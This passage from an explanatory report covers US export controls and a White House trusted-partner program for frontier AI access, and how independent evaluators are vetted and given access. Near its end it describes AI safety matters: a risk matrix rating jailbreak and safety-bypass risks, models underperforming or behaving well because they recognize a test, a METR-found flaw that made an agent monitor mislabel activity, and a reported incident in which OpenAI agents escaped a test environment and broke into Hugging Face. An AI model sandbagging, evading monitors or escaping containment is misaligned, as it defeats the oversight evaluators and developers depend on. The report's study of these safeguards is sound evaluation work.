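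The settlement fits both explanations of the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The annex gave the government a list of organizations that the government itself had approved, which officials said was missing when SK Telecom gained access. After the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government thus kept its influence over the list after it stopped requiring a license.

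### Is using a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

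Lawyers doubted that either ground covered a person typing questions into a model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

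Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that an ordinary exchange with a model is probably not a release, because the user sees the answer but not the parameters or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

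Commerce could reply that access does amount to release, because distillation lets a user copy a model's abilities from its answers. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one.

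A better argument for the department is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what generates the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four US developers plain questions about military equipment. Every model gave information that an expert thought would probably count as controlled in at least one category, though nobody checked its accuracy by building anything. On this theory, Commerce could require a license for particular answers. But its letter named the two models without identifying any controlled item they would help make.

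Export-control law fits much better when a partner gets deeper access. Rozenshtein calls a model's parameters the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. Giving a foreign evaluator a copy of them would look far more like an export than letting it send queries.

The order's geographic reach was just as unusual. The military-intelligence provision applies to a set list of countries, but Commerce used it to require a license for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown grants that the models' capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide rule on these grounds unprecedented. A rule limited to the listed countries would have spared Anthropic's British and Canadian staff and its partners in Korea and Japan, though the company would still have had the same difficulty identifying users of Fable 5.

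Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised many of these objections in a June 18 letter to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked which criteria Anthropic would have to meet to get the controls lifted, and whether the government had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

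Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion, a US company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It asked the judge to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statutes. It also claimed a contractual right to the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. No judge ruled on whether Commerce had exceeded its powers, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has tools to limit a model's distribution.

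### Nationality is a different test from ownership

The White House objected to SK Telecom because of who might influence the company. Ten days after the expansion, Commerce applied a different test, based on the definition of a foreign person in the export regulations. That definition covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organization not incorporated in the United States. A company's ownership does not affect whether it counts as foreign.

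Under the order, access to Mythos 5 depended on whether the user was a foreign person. A security firm owned by a Chinese state fund could have kept using the model if it was incorporated in Delaware and all its engineers were US citizens, but a Canadian engineer at an American hospital would have lost access. The order also treated SK Telecom the same as the Korea Internet & Security Agency, an allied government's security body.

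The two tests also require different work from a developer. The developer reviews each organization's ownership once and can take weeks to do it, since owners rarely change, but it has to apply a nationality rule to each person at each login. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that a nationality rule can also cover people who use a model indirectly. If a firm's sales software or coding tool passes requests to the model, the firm has to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who uses that tool. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to let it collect citizenship data.

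Nobody could have built such checks in an evening for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Mythos 5 had only a small number of partners, and for them the June 26 letter went back to approving organizations and allowed access for each approved organization's foreign employees. This made access practical again, but the government had to rely on each organization to know its own staff.

The June 12 order immediately affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that it could have barred some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw that worried the government. The wider industry also depends heavily on foreign researchers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a 2023 finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad. A nationality rule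 would exclude a smaller share, because many of these researchers have become citizens or permanent residents.

Foreign testers were in the same position. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, and under the order it would have needed a license to continue. Anthropic described the organizations approved on June 26 as American, so the institute apparently had to wait until the order was fully withdrawn four days later. The order therefore kept out one of the few bodies that had already tried to break the safeguards, while the US government was arguing that they were too weak.

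After the cutoff, Japan's government, which had planned to use the models for cyber defense, increased its contacts with OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. In South Korea, Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, warned that such a cutoff could happen again at any time and that countries need their own AI capabilities.

### Government help with vetting employees

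*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a way to control foreign employees' access without excluding them as a group. Defense contractors and chipmakers already use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions. The article wants AI developers to adopt these plans and to match the depth of each check to the harm an employee could do:

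- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run tests for cyber or weapons abilities would go through a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could copy a model's parameters or disable its safeguards would face checks modeled on those for a US security clearance, and these would continue for as long as they held the role.

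The review of contacts follows a defense-export rule under which nationality alone does not bar a person. Reviewers look instead for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. These factors are a better guide to risk than a passport, but they aren't neutral. A researcher who grew up in China and phones family there every week may need a closer look than a colleague who has large debts but no relatives there, because the calls count as continuing contact. The clearance guidelines at the top level do consider financial vulnerability.

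The article proposes that the government help with vetting because developers can't do the most sensitive part alone. They have no access to counterintelligence files. Most also have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry and let the person request the report. These rules could let someone suspected of working for a foreign intelligence service read the investigator's findings. Under the proposal, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June 12 letter already lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer AI companies. The article also suggests that Congress could override the state rules for a narrow set of roles.

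Secret recommendations would fill a real gap, but an employee who lost a job because of one couldn't correct a mistaken identity or explain an innocent trip. The developer would also have to trust the government to act in good faith, and Anthropic was fighting the government in court at the time. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could hear appeals without showing the employee the file, though the article does not propose this.

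Even with good vetting, giving Chinese nationals access to controlled technology would remain difficult. Existing exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but no exception that broad covers Chinese nationals. Each would need an individual license and would have to stay away from the controlled work while the application was pending. For military technical data, US policy is to refuse these licenses altogether. According to the article, developers can therefore be expected to keep Chinese nationals out of work that deliberately draws weapons-related answers from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, but let them use the model for other work.

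## The White House trusted-partner program

On June 2, ten days before Commerce sent its export-control letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 sets out a more regular way to decide who gets early access to powerful models. Under this voluntary program, a developer first shows a model to the government, and the two then choose together which outside organizations, the trusted partners, may use it early.

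### The steps in the order

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the program, in consultation with White House advisers and the Commerce Department. It has four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber abilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
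2. The NSA director decides whether a particular model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development.
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government select those partners together.

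Under the order, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, not before public release, as press reports often describe them. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may then have the model before the public does, so a developer that used the full 30 days could keep a model from the public for considerably longer than a month.

The threshold is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the program unless it was also very good at hacking.

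The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order gives only a purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Such organizations would do badly under Anthropic's criteria for Glasswing, because an attack on a rural hospital would affect far fewer than 100 million people. Officials could use the stated purpose to justify choosing either small, poorly defended organizations or the largest software companies.

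The order also contains no test of a partner's ownership, staff or security. It requires protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but these apply to the government's own access. A company in SK Telecom's position could not tell from the order which foreign ties would count against an applicant.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company that officials keep off the list can't sue on the basis of the order itself.

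### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

The government tried the idea before it had finished the rules. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

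The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, fewer than half as many as Anthropic's Glasswing had at launch. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But according to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI sent the White House a list and got feedback, but its executives could not explain in detail how officials reached their decisions (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). OpenAI therefore could not tell a rejected customer what to change.

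The model fell below OpenAI's threshold for its most dangerous class. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not turn them into a complete working exploit on its own. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. The government was restricting the successor to Mythos Preview at the time, so this comparison may explain the request better than OpenAI's threshold does.

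The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined GPT-5.6 during the preview. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. It launched the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default". It objected that the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it wanted to work out a repeatable procedure with the administration. OpenAI loses sales when a launch is delayed, so it had a commercial reason to object. Its point about defenders is still sound, though a 13-day delay harms them much less than a delay of several months would.

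The order provides for the government to help select partners, so Quartz was only partly right that the government-curated list went beyond the order's voluntary review. But officials were selecting partners before they had set the threshold and written the framework, which were supposed to come first and which they had until August to finish.

### Gold Eagle

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its staff would coordinate scanning so that groups do not interfere with each other, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. Glasswing had shown the need for a clearinghouse, since its partners found flaws much faster than anyone could check and repair them.

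In July the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which CNBC reported would do more than handle vulnerabilities. According to Quartz, a person familiar with the plans said Gold Eagle would create a central government body with authority to decide which partners get new models. The Next Web concluded in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government would have to explicitly approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

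Companies take part voluntarily, an official at the White House told CNBC, and the government doesn't "provide approvals" for releases. This does not contradict the report, because a government can let a developer decide whether to release a model and still decide which organizations may use it before release.

But CNBC's account of Gold Eagle's powers came from one unnamed person, and the order gives the clearinghouse no role in selecting partners. In August, The Next Web described Gold Eagle's role more narrowly, saying that it finds vulnerabilities and that a separate framework determines which models need a government review.

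Giving both jobs to one body would have a practical advantage, because staff who see the worst unpatched flaws would know which software maintainers most need a powerful model. But a company that depended on this body for early access would find it hard to refuse requests for information about its own vulnerabilities, even though cooperation with the clearinghouse is supposed to be voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

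On August 3 the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the document with a wider group of companies the next day but did not plan to publish it or show it to companies outside the process (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

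People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither of these conditions.
- Open models, which anyone can download, are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once they are public.
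- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security storage. Detailed logs record who uses them, and there are limits on which employees may do so.
- Officials from across the administration take part in the review, so no single office controls it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit model versions as close as possible to the ones they would release, which leaves the companies less time to fix any problems testers find.

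The reported definition seems broader than the order's, since a national security risk could come from biology as well as hacking. Developers can't easily tell from it whether their models are covered, so they will probably have to ask.

Secure storage and access logs are sensible controls, but their value depends on where the model is kept. It is unclear from Axios' account whether the storage belongs to the government or the developer. If the government holds a copy of the parameters, thieves could steal them from a second place, and logs would not undo the loss. It is also unclear whether the limits on employees apply to officials, the developer's staff or both. They more likely apply to officials, because the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access.

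These are all controls on the government's review. None of the reported provisions specifies how a company qualifies as a trusted partner, what security it must have or who can remove it from the program. The Information reported confusion about the program.

It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. The UK has the most at stake, because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before release. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it might still have to wait up to 30 days while the US government uses a model first. If it doesn't, developers may have to choose between following the framework and working with one of their most experienced outside testers. In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, still listed sharing models with foreign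 governments as an unanswered question (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. Without those reports, outsiders can't compare the government's findings with its decisions about access.

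The framework remained unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it, and on October 13, when Conner's article appeared.

### Model releases since August

Later releases also began with a small group of partners, but the government's part in choosing them is harder to see.

| Model | First outside users | Wider release | Known government role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies, from June 26 | July 9 | Asked for the limit, approved the partners and tested the model |
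| GPT-6 Astra | Some organizations in Daybreak, from September 3 | Promised within days, with limits on advanced cyber work | None in OpenAI's explanation |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders, from October 28 | November 10 | Pre-release testing |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cyber risk. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It first gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work, and planned to include more defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI attributed the delay and the limits on access to its own safety policy and did not mention the White House framework.

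OpenAI nevertheless planned to release Astra to its paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-5.6, which OpenAI considered less dangerous, had been limited to approved partners for almost two weeks. Stronger safeguards may explain the difference. The government may also have tested Astra before the launch, in which case the review wasn't public.

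Google was more open about the testing of Gemini 4 Carbon. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in TrustList's software directory, Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process and would widen access gradually through its own Fairwind Program for trusted partners. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* on November 10, also 13 days after the first partners got access. The available accounts of Carbon and Astra don't show whether officials approved individual partners.

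Anthropic has given the clearest public confirmation of joint selection, stating since October that it and the government together review every applicant for its most permissive cyber tier. These decisions became more important after Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models at the end of November, because a company it leaves out now doesn't know when a public release will come. Companies left out of the GPT-5.6 or Carbon preview had to wait at most 13 days.

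### Is participation voluntary?

White House officials have consistently said that the program is voluntary. When Axios reported in July that the government had approved GPT-5.6 for release, an official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The order supports this as a matter of law, because it contains no penalty for a developer that stays out of the program or releases a model against the government's wishes.

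But OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article argues that the export controls imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier were an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, similarly describes the program as a de facto system of involuntary licensing.

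No developer has openly refused a request made under the finished framework, so the consequences of refusing are untested. The nearest precedent is Fable 5, which Commerce restricted after Anthropic, according to David Sacks, refused to fix or withdraw it. Any developer would consider this before refusing a similar request. OpenAI complied but publicly criticized the process, and it still got its full release within two weeks, so the government was willing to tolerate open disagreement from a company that complied.

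The debate over whether developers take part freely also omits the applicants. If OpenAI and the government agree on 20 companies, the 21st applicant has no say and cannot opt out of the consequences. Whether the selection was fair matters much more to that company than whether OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily.

### The dispute over secrecy

An article from the Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of what secret criteria would allow. Before an election, the government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee, without telling anyone. The president could also hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The article cites the administration's long fight with Anthropic as a reason to take the risk of retaliation seriously. It offers no evidence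 that officials have picked partners for political reasons, but outsiders would have trouble finding any such evidence because the criteria and most of the partners' names are secret.

Another complaint is that secrecy favors large firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that smaller AI companies had already complained in August. A developer that commented on the draft can plan its launch around the review, while a newcomer may not learn the requirements until it has a model ready.

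The harm to many small developers may be limited for now. Companies with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework, and developers of open models are exempt, so neither group has to go through the 30-day review. The disadvantage is greater for a small company close to building a covered model and for a security firm whose competitors get early access.

The administration has some good reasons for secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that some of it may be unavoidable. A published benchmark could show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most. Officials may also know from a secret source that spies have penetrated an applicant's network, and explaining why they rejected the applicant could expose that source.

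A secret threshold is also harder to game, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them while keeping most of the ability they are meant to measure. But developers have the strongest motive to game the tests, and the order lets the government share its assessments with them where appropriate. Keeping the threshold from hospitals and independent researchers therefore does little to prevent gaming.

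Informal decisions are also quick. OpenAI went from a restricted preview to a public launch in 13 days, while a rulemaking with public comment usually takes months, and by then the model might be out of date. This is a good reason to let officials act before every rule is final, but it became weaker once they had a finished document they could publish in a day.

These arguments justify classifying the benchmark much better than they justify keeping the criteria for partners secret. Publishing a rule that partners must screen their staff, for example, would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests a model. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" something to everyone. With that reply, the official claimed discretion over what to release but gave no security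 reason for withholding the framework.

A hostile applicant could arrange to meet published criteria, as it could with Anthropic's list for Red Team Access, so the government would need to keep the right to refuse an applicant on classified grounds. Publishing the criteria would at least let an honest company know what it had to do before applying.

### What the critics ask for

The coalition that Stan describes wants the framework made public. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further, starting with hearings on the Anthropic export controls and the GPT-5.6 preview. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. It proposes a law that would:

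- set clear procedures and safety requirements for frontier models
- give the president a temporary power to restrict a model
- require the government to disclose any restriction
- let courts review it
- possibly let Congress override it

The article names two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Several senators have also written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

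Most of these proposals would protect a developer whose model the government wants to block, but they would do less for an organization seeking access. Congress could hardly override a partner list that lasts 13 days, and a court can't easily judge whether officials wrongly rejected an applicant without knowing the criteria. The applicant would also need to know why it was rejected. A foreign investor under US security review has a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but the order doesn't give a rejected applicant the same right.

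Disclosure could help if it covered partners as well as restrictions. Publishing the names during a preview would show attackers who want the model whom to target, but that reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the model is public. The government could then publish the list of partners it had approved and the number it had refused, and anyone could check whether the list included one party's national committee but not the other's.

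## Independent evaluators and how they qualify for access

An organization that wants to test an unreleased model usually has to negotiate its own contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely see the terms. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, found that there was no shared international standard for giving evaluators access and that developers decided case by case.

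### Who tests unreleased models

METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. These private evaluators need the developer's consent for access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI promises outside evaluation in its safety policy "when available and feasible", and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate". A developer can therefore turn down any particular evaluator without breaking its own policy.

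The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, also rely on developers' cooperation, which CAISI gets through voluntary agreements. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the risks of using AI systems from rival countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes detailed access to their safeguards. This included several versions of the filters that screen requests, the scores those filters produced and lists of known vulnerabilities, according to a January 2026 paper on external access by Charnock and colleagues.

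Lawmakers have begun to require outside evaluation, but without giving any particular evaluator a right of access. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to hiring outside evaluators as part of meeting their duties under the AI Act. Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law.

### What an evaluator has to show

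The EU code's test for the evaluator is short. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. An evaluator therefore has to be both competent and independent. Most of the code's other tests concern what the developer provides. As Charnock and colleagues summarize them:

- Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators get at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, they also get the model's specification, its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under), training data, test sets and past results.
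- Under Appendix 3.3, the evaluation has to cover how well the safeguards work, including when someone tries to defeat them.
- Under Measure 3.5, outsiders who monitor a model after release get the versions with the fewest safeguards and can read the model's written reasoning.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a new body for evaluation organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators see the developer's own test results and know the system's existing vulnerabilities, where relevant.

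The forum's minimum conditions are stricter about independence for evaluators who work inside a developer. These evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties with the developer or payments that depend on the result. Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic, so it would have trouble meeting the condition on commercial ties.

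Besides expertise and independence, developers care about information security and confidentiality. Hurel and colleagues would have an evaluator's security assessed before it gets access, and would also have its staff screened. Confidentiality is harder to check. An evaluator that works for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, even if its staff follow a nondisclosure agreement and share no documents, because they still remember how a competitor solved a problem.

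A waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor would help. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that with strong restrictions of this kind, an outside evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to go straight to a competitor.

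These criteria are hard to meet together because expertise is scarce. The most experienced evaluators are likely to know the most about several rivals' models, and many people with the right skills have worked for a developer. For this reason, Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider a blanket ban on past connections impractical and prefer that conflicts of interest be disclosed and managed.

### RUSI's framework for matching access to risk

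The RUSI framework is the most detailed attempt so far to work out which safeguards an evaluator's access requires. Hurel and colleagues developed it with 39 experts, mainly in three workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the work, and it also decides which evaluators may test its own models. The framework covers only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, so its ratings don't apply to the UK institute or CAISI.

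It has seven categories of risk, plus "weaponisation", meaning real-world harm, as a possible outcome. The summary counts six types of access and the main text counts seven, but the matrix itself has eight rows:

- sending queries
- reading the model's internals
- changing the internals
- seeing or adjusting the configuration, such as the system prompt
- seeing training data
- seeing evaluation data and results
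- using the tools and outside systems connected to the model
- reaching the computing infrastructure that runs it

The paper gives each combination of access and risk a severity rating. High means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main way to carry out the attack. Low means the access contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

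Suppose an evaluator asks only to send queries. The matrix and the accompanying list of safeguards give the following picture:

| Risk | What could happen through queries | Severity | Some matching safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone trains a copy on the model's answers | Medium | Session logs, a duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone maps the model's abilities to help build a similar one | Low | Review of query patterns, a ban on collecting answers for distillation |
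| Model manipulation | Not applicable, since queries don't change the model | None | None listed |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone finds wordings that defeat the safeguards | High | A time limit on testing, agreed rules for disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Someone spreads a jailbreak that others use to do harm | Medium | Vetting of the evaluator, a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
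| Accidental exposure | The evaluator reveals a weakness by mistake | Low | Security training, a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Login details leak or staff share them carelessly | Medium | Hardware security keys, a security assessment beforehand |
| Access persistence | The account stays in use beyond the approved period or purpose | Medium | Credentials that expire automatically |

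Only jailbreaks are rated high, and many evaluators are given access to find them. The rating is therefore a reason to agree in advance on how the evaluator stores a working jailbreak, whom it tells and when it may publish, but not a reason to refuse access.

The authors give access to a model's internals higher risk ratings. If an evaluator can read the internals, they rate the risks of theft and accidental exposure as high. If it can also change them, they rate manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access persistence as high, and they consider this the riskiest type of access overall. Yet their list of safeguards has no entry for manipulation. Some of their measures against jailbreaks, such as letting evaluators retrain the model only in an isolated environment, would also help against manipulation, but a developer would have to work out any other safeguards itself.

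The ratings show how much a type of access contributes to an attack but not how much damage the attack would do. Theft through direct access to the parameters and jailbreaking through queries are both rated high, even though a developer can often repair a jailbreak and can't recover a stolen model. The authors call the ratings indicative and want to check them against data from real evaluations. For now, developers can use the matrix as a checklist but shouldn't add the ratings into a score.

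The framework also gives little detail on vetting itself. It lists "third-party vetting" as a safeguard against weaponisation and makes it a joint responsibility of developer and evaluator, but doesn't specify what to check. Although the framework identifies state-sponsored attackers as a concern, none of its listed safeguards checks who owns or funds the evaluator.

### How much access makes a result reliable

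A developer can also protect its model by giving evaluators very little access, but then it learns less from them. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine access to the model with information and time. RUSI's framework uses the same labels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safeguards and versions saved during training | System prompt, broad topics of the training data, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
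| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, answer probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Also detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internals and safety filters | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

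In the paper's interpretation, the levels correspond to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though the code allows other readings. By the paper's criteria, the one-week evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meet even the lowest level.

Because AL1 includes models without safeguards, an evaluator at this level may need closer vetting for misuse than one that studies the internals of a much weaker model.

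The argument for deeper access is that queries alone can mislead. No evaluator can try every wording, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at drawing out a model's abilities. A model that fails a dangerous task may be unable to do it, or may be underperforming because of its training or system prompt. A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test, a concern Apollo raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. An evaluator that can see the model's internals or retrain it has better ways to tell these explanations apart.

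Too little access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator with more time and background information can investigate a surprising result by repeating the test to find out whether it was a fluke.

Evaluators sometimes have to take the developer's word for things they can't check. When METR was testing an OpenAI model, for example, OpenAI gave it a useful statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

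The evidence for full access comes mostly from models whose parameters are public. As of January 2026, no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators full access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 right away, because they can probably manage the risks with existing technical and legal safeguards.

Some direct evidence supports letting evaluators see how a developer works. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe one of the flaws METR found, in which changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator sending queries to the model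 from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

Working on the developer's premises can also be safer than working remotely. The evaluator uses one of the developer's laptops, so the developer doesn't have to send login details to the evaluator's network, where a thief might find them. But an evaluator in the office may overhear conversations unrelated to the evaluation. Developers can limit this risk by giving evaluators a separate workspace and checking what they take out of the building.

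### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Vetting should cover independence because a developer that picks its own tester can pick a lenient one, or commission several tests and publicize the one it likes. If five evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is about 67 percent. An evaluator that hopes for another contract also has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

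METR's work for OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a useful test of how independent an evaluator can be from the company that chose it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

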